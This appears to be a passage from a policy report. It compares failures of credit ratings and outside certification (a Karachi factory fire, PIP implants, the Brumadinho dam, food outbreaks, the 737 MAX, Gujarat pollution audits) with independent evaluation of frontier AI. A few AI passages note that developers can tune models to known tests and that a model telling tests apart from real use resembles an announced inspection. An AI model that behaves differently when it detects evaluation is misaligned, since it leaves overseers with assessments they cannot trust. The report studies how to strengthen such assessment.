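Actual losses on the mortgage securities were much smaller than the downgrades suggested. Ospina and Uhlig (2018), in *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008*, followed repayments on privately issued mortgage securities to the end of 2013. By then, triple-A securities had lost 2.3% on average, and the subprime ones had done particularly well despite their downgrades. The study does not cover the CDOs, where the agencies' errors had compounded.

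A 2.3% loss left most of the securities' value intact, but it was much larger than a triple-A rating implied. Even if Levin's figure of 0.05% were a yearly rate, eight years of such losses would add up to only 0.4%. Losses could have been higher if the American government had not spent heavily to support banks and the housing market during those years.

### Inflated ratings or honest mistakes?

HousingWire's *Credit ratings agencies a 'key cause' of the financial crisis* reports S&P's defence that it had not foreseen how fast and how far house prices would fall. Many forecasters who did not sell ratings made the same mistake. If that mistake fully explained the failed ratings, we would expect to find that the agencies had applied their models faithfully and that the models were wrong.

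In *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, Griffin and Tang compared the ratings of 916 CDOs with the output of an agency's own model. The triple-A tranches were on average 12.1% larger than the model implied. CDOs that did worst in the model tended to get the most generous adjustments, and those with larger adjustments later suffered more severe downgrades. The unadjusted model predicted performance better than the adjusted ratings did, which suggests that the agency did not have good reasons to overrule it. The model's own assumptions were also far too optimistic, so the adjustments inflated ratings that honest error had already made too high.

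How competition contributed is less clear. If issuers shopped for ratings, as the formal models describe, a CDO with only one rating should be riskier on average, because the issuer may have left out an agency that judged it more harshly. Benmelech and Dlugosz, in *The Credit Rating Crisis* (2009), found signs of this, as tranches with a single rating were more likely to be downgraded. However, *Rating Shopping or Catering?* found that triple-A tranches rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by only one of them.

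Its explanation is catering, in which an agency relaxes its own judgement to match a competitor. Moody's and S&P often disagreed considerably about how closely defaults were correlated, and even about the quality of the underlying assets, yet they typically approved triple-A tranches of the same size. When one agency's assumptions were more lenient, the other tended to adjust its own result upwards. Investors paid extra for securities with two ratings, presumably because they thought the agencies had reached the same view independently. Shopping and catering could both have occurred, since an agency that expects clients to shop has a reason to cater to them.

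### Why ordinary bond ratings did better

The agencies have a much better record with corporate bonds. Fewer than 1% of companies rated triple-A have defaulted within ten years, and default rates rise fairly steadily as grades fall. The agencies can be slow to downgrade, though. White points out that they still rated Enron investment grade five days before it went bankrupt in 2001. But the three agencies' corporate ratings did not collapse as their CDO ratings did, even though issuers paid for both.

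Several differences probably account for this. Agencies had watched companies through many recessions, while subprime securities were new and had existed only while house prices were rising. A company has a business to run and cannot easily redesign itself to get a better rating, but a bank could adjust a CDO until the model produced the largest possible triple-A tranche. Adjusting a CDO this way tended to fill it with the risks the model underestimated. Investors could also learn that a company was in trouble from its share price or from independent analysts.

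Corporate ratings show that third-party assessments can work well even when the party being assessed pays for them. But corporate ratings also gave mortgage ratings unearned credibility, because both used the same letter grades and investors assumed the grades meant the same thing.

### Taking ratings out of the rules

Section 939A of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required every federal agency to review its rules and replace any reliance on credit ratings with another standard of creditworthiness. The act left the issuer-pays model largely unchanged. The Senate investigators also wanted the SEC to rank the rating agencies by how accurate their ratings had been.

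In October 2010 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation among major economies, published principles with a similar aim. It wanted authorities to remove ratings from laws and standards wherever they had a suitable alternative. It also wanted banks and large investors to make their own credit assessments instead of relying "mechanistically" on ratings, though they could still consult them. It expected less of small investors. The principles covered bank regulation, central banks' lending, fund managers' investment limits and private contracts.

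In *An Assessment of the Credit Rating Agencies*, White favours making each regulated institution justify its bond holdings to its regulator. An institution could do the research itself or buy advice from anyone it trusted, but it could no longer satisfy the regulator by citing a rating. Regulators would then need enough skilled staff to judge the justifications. Ratings had been attractive partly because they let regulators avoid that work.

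American regulators replaced credit ratings with rules that rely on firms' own assessment more in some cases than in others. Banks must now determine for themselves whether a bond's issuer can meet its commitments, and cannot rely on a rating alone. But many banks calculate the capital they hold against securitised loans using a formula set by regulators, based on the tranche's position and how many of the loans are in arrears. The formula takes account of the underlying loans, which Moody's CDO ratings did not, but it leaves little room for the bank's own view. For loans to foreign governments, the rules use country risk scores from the OECD, which are also outside assessments.

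State insurance regulators replaced agency ratings of insurers' mortgage securities with loss estimates from investment firms, hiring PIMCO in 2009 and then its competitor BlackRock. These estimates took into account the price an insurer had paid and didn't depend on an agency that the issuer had chosen. Insurers still based their capital on an outside assessment, and they continued to use agency ratings for most of their other bonds.

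The Federal Reserve returned to relying on credit ratings during the pandemic. When it created a programme to buy corporate bonds in 2020, its rules on which bonds qualified referred explicitly to the major agencies' ratings, according to the Progressive Policy Institute. The Fed needed a test it could apply to many companies within weeks, and had no other ready.

The Financial Stability Board's own 2014 review found that progress in reducing reliance on ratings had been uneven and that authorities struggled to find alternatives. It is easy to verify that a rating has been removed from a rule, but much harder to measure whether a bank's analysts now examine bonds more carefully, and there is little direct evidence that they do. Many investment funds also set limits by rating in their own guidelines, which section 939A does not cover.

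### What carries over to AI

Frontier AI resembles mortgage securities more than corporate bonds because the models are new and change quickly, and assessors have not seen how they behave in bad conditions. Developers can also adjust a model until it does well on known tests, much as banks adjusted CDOs to get high ratings.

Ratings that rely on other ratings are a particular concern. A company may sell a medical or legal assistant built on another developer's frontier model. If an auditor approved the assistant partly because the model had passed an evaluation, any mistake in that evaluation would carry over to the approval, as mistakes in mortgage ratings did to the ratings that relied on them. Many products depend on the same few models, so they could fail together, and certifying each product separately would make the risk look more spread out than it is.

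A law that allowed businesses to use only certified models could cause the same sudden exits as investment-grade rules. Withdrawing a model's certificate would force hospitals, banks and government offices to stop using it at the same time. An assessor who knew this might hesitate to withdraw the certificate, even with good evidence that the model was dangerous.

So far, the financial incentives are less alike. Moody's earned fees on hundreds of CDOs a year, while METR accepts no payment from developers, and most outside assessments of frontier AI are still individual projects. Anthropic's contract with Accenture is closer to the issuer-pays model. Assessors that take no fees still depend on developers for access, so they may feel some of the same pressure to stay on good terms with them.

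AI assessors also lack the long record of defaults that lets investors check corporate ratings. After thousands of bonds, anyone can compare the ratings with which bonds paid. Catastrophes caused by AI are too rare for such a comparison, and a developer's "low" risk has no agreed numerical meaning. The Senate investigators wanted rating agencies ranked by accuracy, but regulators could rank AI assessors this way only on smaller predictions that outsiders can check soon afterwards.

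Bond investors could have assessed more of the risk themselves. Data on the underlying mortgages existed, and the sceptical firms in the regulators' comparison had their own experts examine the assets. A hospital that buys access to an AI model can test it on its own tasks, but it cannot inspect the developer's training records or internal monitoring. So in AI, the Financial Stability Board's advice to make one's own assessment is realistic mainly for the developer, which has the evidence and most of the people who understand it.

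## What happened when certified products, factories and dams failed?

Investors who trusted triple-A mortgage ratings lost money, but misplaced trust in certificates for buildings, medical devices and food can also injure or kill people. Outside auditors approved a garment factory in Karachi, a French brand of breast implants, a Brazilian dam and two American food companies before each failed. Courts, official inquiries and journalists later established much about what the auditors examined, what the owners knew and who relied on the results.

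### The Ali Enterprises fire

On 11 September 2012 a fire at the Ali Enterprises factory in Karachi killed more than 250 people. A Pakistani court concluded in 2020 that arsonists had started it, but the state of the building explains much of the death toll. According to a federal report cited in *Time Line of the Ali Enterprises Case*, by the labour rights group Clean Clothes Campaign, the factory had no fire alarms, both exits on the second floor were permanently locked, and grids covered the windows. An illegally built wooden mezzanine burned quickly and blocked the stairs.

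Three weeks earlier, the Italian company RINA had certified Ali Enterprises under SA8000, a standard that covers nine areas of working conditions, including health and safety, child labour and minimum wages. Social Accountability International (SAI) created the standard, and a related organisation accredits the firms that issue certificates, including RINA. RINA never visited the factory. It subcontracted the audit to RI&CA, which had no accreditation of its own and approved an unusually high share of the Pakistani factories it audited. Buyers who trusted the certificate because of SAI's or RINA's reputation were relying on RI&CA's work.

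*Italy-based firm under fire for Karachi factory disaster* (Zaheer, 2012) reports that an SA8000 audit covers a company's policies, procedures and documentation. According to Clean Clothes Campaign's *Fire kills 286*, SAI noted in its own report on the Karachi fire that the auditors had missed falsified documents and had not gained access to parts of the factory. Survivors said they had to lie to auditors about their working conditions or lose their jobs. One worker recalled that fire extinguishers appeared only on the days auditors visited.

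Some warning signs would have been harder to hide. Police estimated that 1,293 workers were in the building when the fire broke out, yet the factory had registered only 268 with the social security institution. An auditor who compared the register with a headcount would have had reason to doubt the factory's other documents.

RINA argues that conditions changed substantially between the audit and the fire about two months later. If so, the certificate was already out of date when the fire broke out, three weeks after RINA issued it.

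The factory's main customer was KiK, a German discount retailer that took about 90% of its production. In *Factory Fire in Karachi* (2014), KiK says that an independent auditor inspected the factory four times, until "no fire safety findings were left". The last audit was in December 2011, and KiK then placed its orders in good faith. The audits may have led to some real repairs. But KiK treated a report with no findings as proof that the factory was safe, when it could also mean that the factory had learned what auditors looked for.

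Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Pakistan* (2020) includes the argument that neither KiK nor the owners had an incentive to improve safety once the factory had its certificate. That is plausible for KiK, but if the factory had staged the audits, as the workers' accounts suggest, the certificate is less likely to have reassured the owners.

No court has decided how far KiK was entitled to rely on the audits. Four people affected by the fire sued KiK in Germany in 2015, but the court dismissed their claim because they had filed it too late. Italian prosecutors opened an investigation into RINA's role. SAI banned subcontracted audits in Pakistan, and the accreditation body revised the standard's requirements on fire safety.

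### Breast implants with the wrong gel

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) began filling breast implants with an unauthorised silicone gel in October 2002. French inspectors discovered this in March 2010. The health ministry recommended that women have the implants removed as a precaution, because they could rupture early and the gel could cause inflammation.

PIP could sell its implants in Europe because it had certificates from TÜV Rheinland, a German company acting as a notified body, which is an organisation that an EU government designates to assess medical devices. TÜV Rheinland approved PIP's quality system in 1997, renewed that approval three times, and certified the design of the implants in 2004 and again in 2009. TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) explains that the company's role was to verify the manufacturer's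 procedures, not to test finished products. Surgeons and patients could not identify the gel by looking at an implant, so they relied on the certification.

The fraud left a trace in records that the auditors checked. *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a judgment of France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, sets out the evidence. PIP's purchases of the authorised gel fell sharply from 2002, and in 2004 it bought none. Yet that year it made about 20,000 implants of the type that required this gel, as many as in the previous three years together. PIP deleted records of its unauthorised gel purchases from its computer system, but it did not add false purchases of the authorised gel. TÜV Rheinland's auditors inspected the purchasing department repeatedly between November 2004 and February 2009.

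TÜV Rheinland argued that comparing purchases with production would have been complex, because PIP bought many raw materials for many products, held stocks from earlier years and sometimes cancelled orders. TÜV saw no reason to try without signs of a problem, and it pointed out that PIP's implants had ruptured about as often as other manufacturers' until late 2009. These arguments are reasonable for a small shortfall in gel, but much weaker when a company buys no gel for a whole year and makes 20,000 implants.

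The French courts also found that PIP's staff hid the unauthorised gel only when they knew an audit was coming. An unannounced visit would therefore have exposed the fraud, as would asking the authorised supplier how much gel it had delivered.

European law had not generally required either step. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017, in a case brought by a German patient, that notified bodies have no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine a manufacturer's business records. They must do whatever is necessary once they have signs that a device may not comply, but an auditor who does only the minimum may never see such signs. The court confirmed that notified bodies exist to protect end users, but left national courts to decide whether patients could claim damages from them (Palmer and Campbell, *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH*, 2017).

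National courts disagreed about whether TÜV Rheinland was at fault. German courts found that it had not violated its duty of care. In France, the appeal court in Aix-en-Provence found no fault in 2015 but held the company liable in a different case in 2021 (Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence, 2021). The Cour de cassation upheld the finding of fault in May 2023, but sent the question of compensation to another court because the Aix judges had held TÜV Rheinland responsible for implants from April 2001, before the fraud began. French criminal courts had meanwhile convicted PIP's managers and treated TÜV Rheinland as one of their victims, which is compatible with the finding of fault because an auditor can be deceived and also careless.

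### The dam at Brumadinho

On 25 January 2019, a dam holding back mining waste collapsed at Vale's iron ore mine near Brumadinho, Brazil, and killed 270 people. About three quarters of the waste escaped in less than five minutes, according to BTW Media. TÜV SÜD, a German certifier separate from TÜV Rheinland, had declared the dam stable in June 2018 and again that September.

TÜV SÜD's engineers had found the danger. They calculated a factor of safety, which compares the strength of a dam with the forces acting on it:

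factor of safety = strength available ÷ strength needed to prevent a collapse

A dam fails when this ratio falls below 1. World Mine Tailings Failures' *Corrego Feijao Safety Audit Summary* (2019) reports that TÜV SÜD calculated 1.09 for the case in which water could not drain from the waste, a margin of 9%. The calculation also indicated that the whole dam would give way at once if it failed. That margin was doubtful because it depended on unreliable readings of water pressure. None of the instruments for detecting movement was correctly installed.

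BBC's *Brazil dam* reports that emails seized by investigators showed TÜV SÜD's analyses had failed to meet the official safety level for certification. The company certified the dam anyway. Business and Human Rights Resource Centre says that TÜV SÜD's staff used new, faulty calculation methods to declare the dam safe, and that Vale largely ignored TÜV SÜD's recommendations. TÜV SÜD had contracts worth €4 million with Vale at and around the site, including one to suggest solutions to the problem that made the dam hard to certify.

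TÜV SÜD replied that the declaration described the dam's condition at the time Vale received the declaration, and that a very comprehensive report accompanied it. That report showed how narrow the margin was. But the declaration gave only a yes or a no, and an inquiry commissioned by Vale's board found that the full supporting analysis never reached the federal dam-safety system.

In September 2018, Vale had also asked Tractebel, another engineering firm, to certify the dam. Public Eye's *When commodity traders get caught* reports, citing Brazilian authorities, that Tractebel's inspectors refused. Vale then obtained a second declaration from TÜV SÜD. Tractebel's refusal was probably the most informative assessment of the dam, but people living and working below it saw only the assessments that it had passed.

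The board's inquiry concluded that some people at Vale knew the dam was fragile but its most senior managers did not. The inquiry, as quoted by the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, described a culture in which obtaining the declarations took priority "regardless of the actual safety situation of the dam". Vale did not consider moving its offices from below the dam, according to The Chemical Engineer's *Vale knew Brazil dam was unstable more than a decade before collapse*. A refusal to certify the dam might have forced Vale to move the people in its path.

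Claims Journal (2019) reports that a panel of experts appointed by Vale's lawyers found that the dam had shown no sign of instability before it collapsed. More frequent visits might therefore have revealed nothing, and the engineers' calculations were the best warning available. Brazilian prosecutors have charged Vale, TÜV SÜD and 16 individuals. Prosecutors in Munich expect to finish their investigation by early 2027, eight years after the disaster.

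### Peanuts and cantaloupes

Many American retailers and food manufacturers require their suppliers to pass an annual audit by a private firm. Two companies received excellent scores before their food caused deadly outbreaks. One was deceiving its customers, while the other believed its food was safe.

Salmonella in products from the Peanut Corporation of America (PCA) caused more than 700 reported illnesses and nine deaths in an outbreak that began in 2008. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Peanut Company President Receives Largest Criminal Sentence in Food Safety Case*, PCA managers fabricated certificates stating that shipments were free of dangerous bacteria when tests had found such bacteria or nobody had tested the shipments. The company's president received a 28-year prison sentence.

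In March 2008 the auditing firm AIB gave PCA's plant in Georgia 910 points out of 1,000, a "superior" rating. PCA had chosen AIB and paid for its audits. A month later a second firm, NSF, gave the plant 91 out of 100, Food Engineering reports. Both auditors worked mainly from what PCA let them see, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. In December AIB's auditor emailed the plant manager to announce another visit, writing "You lucky guy. I am your AIB auditor", and the plant earned "superior" again. *Stupak statement on industry's role in protecting the nation's food supply* (2009) quotes the email as evidence of a cosy relationship.

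The checks on the Peanut Corporation of America (PCA) plant had problems besides who paid the auditor. *Audits and inspections are never enough* (Powell, Erdozain and colleagues, 2013) reports that the auditor was an expert in fresh produce and did not know that peanuts could carry salmonella. State inspectors, whom PCA did not pay, also found only minor problems at the plant.

Nestlé USA sent its own auditors to PCA's Georgia plant in 2002. They found rodent droppings, live beetles and no plan for controlling salmonella. In 2006 they found similar problems at PCA's Texas plant, and Nestlé rejected the company as a supplier. Kellogg instead relied on the AIB audits, certificates from suppliers, and some testing and risk assessment of its own. According to CIDRAP News' *Lawmakers grill food companies over use of tainted ingredients* (2009), Kellogg's chief executive asked Congress how a company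 could manage a supplier willing to put consumers at risk. Kellogg and two other buyers had never asked PCA whether any of its salmonella tests were positive.

The buyers could also have learned more from the audits they had. An earlier outside audit gave the Georgia plant a good rating, but Congressman Henry Waxman pointed out that it also showed the plant had no critical control points, the steps at which a food company must control a hazard. The audit report showed that PCA had no plan to kill salmonella.

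In 2011, cantaloupes from Jensen Farms, a family business in Colorado, caused a listeria outbreak that had infected 146 people and killed 30 by January 2012. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Report on the Investigation of the Outbreak of Listeria monocytogenes in Cantaloupe* (2012) draws on interviews with the farm's owners, its auditors, its distributor and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

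The auditing firm Primus Labs had used a subcontractor, Bio Food Safety, to audit the farm. In August 2010, Bio Food Safety's president, Jerry Walzel, scored the packing facility at 95%, or "superior". The owners say they then asked how to improve, and Walzel told them that their cooling machine was a possible "hotspot" because it reused its water. They replaced it with equipment that had processed potatoes and, unlike the old machine, did not use chlorinated water. Walzel told investigators that he could not remember whether he had given any advice.

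A different auditor spent about four hours at the facility on 25 July 2011 and gave it 96%. He wrote on the front page of his report that the washing water contained no antimicrobial solution, but took off no points for it. Walzel explained that Primus audits deducted points only for breaking FDA regulations, and the FDA had issued only guidance on cantaloupes. The farm's score had risen by a point after the farm made the two changes that the FDA later named as probable causes of the outbreak. In September FDA inspectors arrived without warning, took 39 samples and found listeria in 13.

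The owners told the committee that because of these inspections and their good record, they had no concerns about their operations before the outbreak. This is the clearest of these cases of an outside verdict weakening an owner's own assessment. The Jensens had wanted to improve safety and had asked for advice. They made a dangerous change, and the next audit gave them no reason to reconsider it.

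The distributor, Frontera Produce, also visited Jensen Farms shortly before the 2011 audit, but its representative focused on paperwork. The auditor found three "major deficiencies" but gave the farm a passing score, which made the deficiencies easy to ignore. Frontera's executives could not recall any buyer asking a farm with a passing grade to fix something.

### When the regulator relied on the manufacturer

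Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The outside body, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), was a government regulator with no need to win Boeing's business, but it delegated some of the certification work to Boeing under a programme that Congress had mandated. For that work, the regulator relied on the manufacturer's own assessment, rather than the manufacturer relying on the regulator's.

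That assessment was wrong about MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down without the pilots' command. A congressional investigation found that Boeing did not classify MCAS as safety-critical, and so avoided closer FAA scrutiny and additional pilot training. The House Transportation Committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) blames faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of transparency by its managers and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA".

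The FAA had experts who could challenge Boeing, but the House committee found that FAA managers had overruled them at Boeing's request, according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes* (2020). The head of the FAA conceded that there was room for improvement but denied that the system was broken.

The case shows why the failures of private auditors are not a reason to trust manufacturers, and why an outsider should help decide what needs checking. OpenAI's safety cases raise the same concern because OpenAI chooses the claims in them.

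### Why the auditors missed so much

In each of these cases, a fairly ordinary step could have revealed the danger to the people who relied on the verdict.

| Case | Basis of the favourable verdict | What would probably have revealed the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Ali Enterprises | Documents, and the parts of the factory that auditors could enter | Trying every exit on an unannounced visit |
| PIP | Procedures, design files and purchasing records | Comparing the gel bought with the implants made |
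| Brumadinho | A revised stability calculation | Publishing the original safety margin and Tractebel's refusal |
| PCA | Announced visits and records the company provided | Testing samples, or obtaining every past salmonella result |
| Jensen Farms | A four-hour visit, scored against regulations | Testing samples, or scoring the farm against FDA guidance |
| 737 MAX | Work partly delegated to Boeing | An independent decision about which systems were safety-critical |

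Advance notice of visits helped owners hide problems. PIP moved its unauthorised gel before visits, and workers at Ali Enterprises described similar preparations. Notice made little difference at Jensen Farms, where the auditor saw and recorded the problem. The FDA's visit there was more useful than the audit, mainly because its inspectors took samples. For AI, the nearest equivalent to an announced visit is a test that the model distinguishes from ordinary use.

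Checking documents can sometimes be an adequate substitute for checking the product. PIP's auditors would have found the fraud if they had compared two sets of figures in its records, because the company had falsified one and left the other alone. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to see how a company allocates its computing power. An auditor could similarly compare the computing power a developer had used with what its declared training runs needed, and ask what any large excess was for.

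The failure at Jensen Farms came most directly from the audit's narrow scope. The president of Primus Labs said that the firm audited clients against baseline industry standards and did not push them towards best practice. He thought it would be a "rogue element" if it held the industry to higher standards. This is a defensible role for an auditor, but a shopper would not guess that a "superior" rating meant close to the legal minimum. At Ali Enterprises the scope was broad enough, since SA8000 covers health and safety, but the auditors did not do what the standard required.

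The effect of auditors' commercial dependence on their clients is harder to isolate. The evidence is strongest at Brumadinho, where the company that certified the dam had €4 million of contracts and changed its method after its first result was too low. At Jensen Farms, the scoring rules would have produced the same 96% score whoever paid for the audit. Nestlé's visits suggest that buyers' own auditors inspect more thoroughly, but the visits took place years before AIB's audits, and the plants may have changed in between. An experiment on pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, is a much cleaner test of who should pay.

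People also assumed that certificates covered more than the auditors had checked. Powell and colleagues write that buyers in the food industry believe an audit fully verifies the product and the process, when it provides only a snapshot. Regulators can make the same mistake about their own approvals. The 737 MAX "was compliant and not safe", according to the chairman of the House Transportation Committee.

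The owners' assessments failed in different ways. The managers of PIP and PCA knew what they were selling and used certificates to persuade others, so more internal assessment would not have helped unless someone outside could see it. The Jensens trusted the audits. At Vale, knowledge of the danger did not reach the top of the company. A large AI developer is probably most at risk of Vale's problem, because its engineers may know how weak the evidence for a "low" risk is while its directors see only the word "low" and a favourable outside review.

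### How often does certification fail?

These cases cannot show how often certification fails, because investigators study disasters and have no reason to study the certified dams that are still standing. Powell and colleagues list more outbreaks that followed high audit scores, including one in 2010 that led to the recall of 500 million eggs. But they note that nobody had measured whether audit scores predict outbreaks. Listing more failures would not answer that question without a count of all the audits.

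Primus Labs reported that it carried out about 15,000 audits a year and passed 98.7% of them in 2010, so the outbreak at Jensen Farms followed one of nearly 15,000 passes a year. Wrong passes may be rare, or many unsafe farms may pass without being linked to an outbreak, since most contaminated food never leads to one that officials can trace.

The pass rate alone limits how much a buyer can learn from a pass. Primus failed only 1.3% of the facilities it audited. If 5% were seriously unsafe, about three quarters of those would have passed even if Primus never failed a safe one. In that best case, a pass would lower the chance that a facility was unsafe from 5% to about 3.7%. If only 1% were unsafe, Primus could have caught every one, so the pass rate cannot prove that its audits were lax.

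Studies that include safe businesses as well as failures are more informative than studies of failures alone. An analysis of more than 160,000 restaurant inspections in Tennessee over seven years, cited by Powell and colleagues, found that restaurants linked to outbreaks had scored no differently from the others. A ten-year study of American railroads found that high audit scores were partly associated with better legal compliance, but not necessarily with better safety. Both studies suggest that scores are a poor way to tell safe businesses from dangerous ones. Inspections could still make all of them safer, for example if every restaurant cleans its kitchen when it expects an inspector.

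Outside inspection has a better reputation in Bangladesh's garment industry. After the Rana Plaza building collapsed in 2013 and killed more than 1,100 people, clothing brands and trade unions signed a binding agreement called the Accord. Independent engineers inspected more than a thousand factories for structural, fire and electrical hazards, published their findings and returned to check the repairs. Factories fixed most of the hazards found in the first inspections, and many labour organisations credit the Accord with making the industry much safer.

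Several differences between the Accord and the audits at Ali Enterprises probably explain much of this. The Accord's inspectors were specialists who examined the buildings themselves. Each inspection produced a public list of repairs with deadlines, so buyers could not treat a factory with many defects as having passed. Brands had to stop buying from factories that refused to make the repairs, and workers could report dangers without going through their managers. Factory owners therefore had reason to find and fix hazards before the engineers came back. The Accord also dealt with dangers that engineers already understood, such as missing fire doors and overloaded columns.

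## Does it matter who chooses and pays the assessor?

Vale and the Peanut Corporation of America each chose and paid the auditor that wrongly passed them, but nobody can rerun those audits to see whether the verdict would change if someone else chose and paid the auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) comes close to such a test. It compares factory pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat at plants that hired their own auditors and at plants that could not.

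### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Gujarat has required yearly audits of its more polluting plants since 1996. A plant hires and pays a private audit firm, which visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollutants in the air and wastewater, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. The rules were strict on paper. Audit teams had to be recertified every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify auditors who filed inaccurate reports.

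Yet auditors, plants and the regulator all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) per audit on average, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, which means many auditors could not have taken all the measurements they reported.

The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. The researchers randomly chose about half for a new system, which ran for the 2009 and 2010 audits and differed from the old one in four ways:

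- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

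Near the end of the second year, engineers also took readings at plants under the old system. The researchers could then compare auditors' reports with independent measurements in both groups.

| Share of readings within the legal limit | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| According to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| According to the engineers | 56% | 62% |
| Gap | 29 points | 5 points |

Under the old system, at least a third of the readings that auditors reported as legal were over the limit. Under the new system, that minimum was about 8%, so a pass gave the regulator much better evidence of compliance.

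Auditors had apparently been inventing numbers. For airborne particles from boilers, 73% of the readings they reported under the old system were between 75% and 100% of the limit. The engineers found only 19% of readings in that range and 59% above the limit. An invented reading just under the limit passes without looking suspiciously low. Some of this continued under the new system, where auditors reported 39% of particle readings in that range and the engineers found 14%.

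Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution at the plants that had not hired them, so the improvement did not come only from attracting more honest firms.

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary), mainly because wastewater was cleaner. The change in air pollution was small enough to be due to chance. The share of readings within the limit hardly rose, because most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. A few extreme readings also strongly affect the average, and capping the top 1% shrinks the effect to 0.11 standard deviations.

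The dirtiest plants had good reason to respond, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the plants. Honest audits made plants do more of their own work on pollution, but in a setting where an honest report was likely to bring a penalty.

### Four changes at once

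Every plant in the new system got the same package of changes, so the experiment cannot show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid. Duflo and colleagues think the changes depended on each other. If a central fund had paid but plants had still chosen their auditors, they could have looked for lenient ones. If the researchers had assigned auditors without setting an adequate fixed fee, auditors would still have had reason to skip measurements. Without the engineers' visits, a plant could more easily have bribed its auditor.

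Weaker evidence is available on two of the parts, accuracy pay and the engineers' visits. When accuracy pay began, reported pollution at plants under the new system rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to plants under the old system. The researchers did not randomise that change, so something else that happened at the same time could have caused the rise. The engineers' visits also appear to have mattered by themselves. Auditors whose work the engineers had recently checked reported more accurately at plants under the old system, perhaps because they realised that engineers might turn up there too.

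A higher fee probably did not make auditors honest by making them better off, because audit firms working under both systems had the extra money whichever plant they visited. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires in which higher wages reduced corruption only when audits were reasonably likely.

The experiment is therefore good evidence for changing the whole arrangement, but much weaker evidence for changing only who pays. Duflo and colleagues also caution that the results may not apply to other industries.

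### Auditors who know their clients

*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) examined nearly 17,000 audits of factories that supply international brands. Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory itself paid for the audit, when someone on the team had audited the factory before, and when the team had less training or experience.

These are correlations, and some have innocent explanations. Factories that pay for their own audits may be better run, and a factory may have fixed the problems that the same auditor found last time. The Gujarat results make it more plausible that payment itself had some effect, since the plants there differed only by chance.

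Limiting how long an auditor can stay with a client may not help much on its own. Gujarat already had a three-year limit when its auditors were inventing readings. Each new firm had the same reason as the last to please the plant, and a reputation for leniency would have helped it find the next client.

One drawback of replacing auditors is that new ones know less about the business. In *Audit Firm Tenure and Fraudulent Financial Reporting*, Carcello and Nagy (2004) found that fraud in American companies' accounts was more common during an audit firm's first three years with a client, and no more common after a long relationship. As a compromise, American rules require the lead partner on an audit to step aside after five years but let the firm stay. An organisation with evaluators inside an AI company could rotate them in a similar way, though it would need enough qualified replacements.

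### Dependence without a fee

METR is funded mainly by donations. It takes no payment from AI companies and refuses donations that employees of frontier AI companies make or direct. Its supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and the UK's AI Security Institute, and it earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. It promises to disclose in its reports any conflict of interest that it cannot remove.

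SecureBio's rule is looser because it bans only payment that depends on the results. That prevents the crudest kind of pressure, but a developer that pays a fixed fee can still hire a different assessor next time.

Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Its arrangement with Accenture does not fit this standard well. According to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic will pay for the work directly because the pooled or government funding it thinks should cover the work does not exist yet. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. A harsh report could therefore put both commercial relationships at risk, and Anthropic has its own reasons not to upset a major customer.

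Accenture as a whole does not need Anthropic's money. Anthropic expects to invest $1 billion over five years, and even if all of it went to Accenture, that would average $200 million a year, compared with Accenture's annual revenue of around $70 billion. But Faculty, which will lead the work, is much smaller, and the managers whose careers depend on this contract may care about it more than the parent company does.

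Assessors who take no money from a developer can still depend on it for access to its models. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it could pay for some of the model use that companies now give it free. But it cannot buy access to an unreleased model if the developer refuses to sell.

An assessor can depend on a developer even without being paid by it, as METR's (2026) unpaid evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 shows. METR drafted a summary for Anthropic's own report on the model, Anthropic could then review and edit it, and METR approved the final version. Most of the evidence also came from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR ran a few tests itself over ten working days.

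METR's funding rules resemble only one of the four changes in Gujarat, the central fund. Developers still decide whether to give METR access, and no second team routinely repeats a random sample of its work.

### The option to leave silently

METR's *Frontier Risk Report* on four AI companies gives an unusually frank account of how the need for good relations with them affected it. The companies had no right to approve the public report, which METR considers a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. But each company could silently leave the pilot any time before approving the release of its non-public information.

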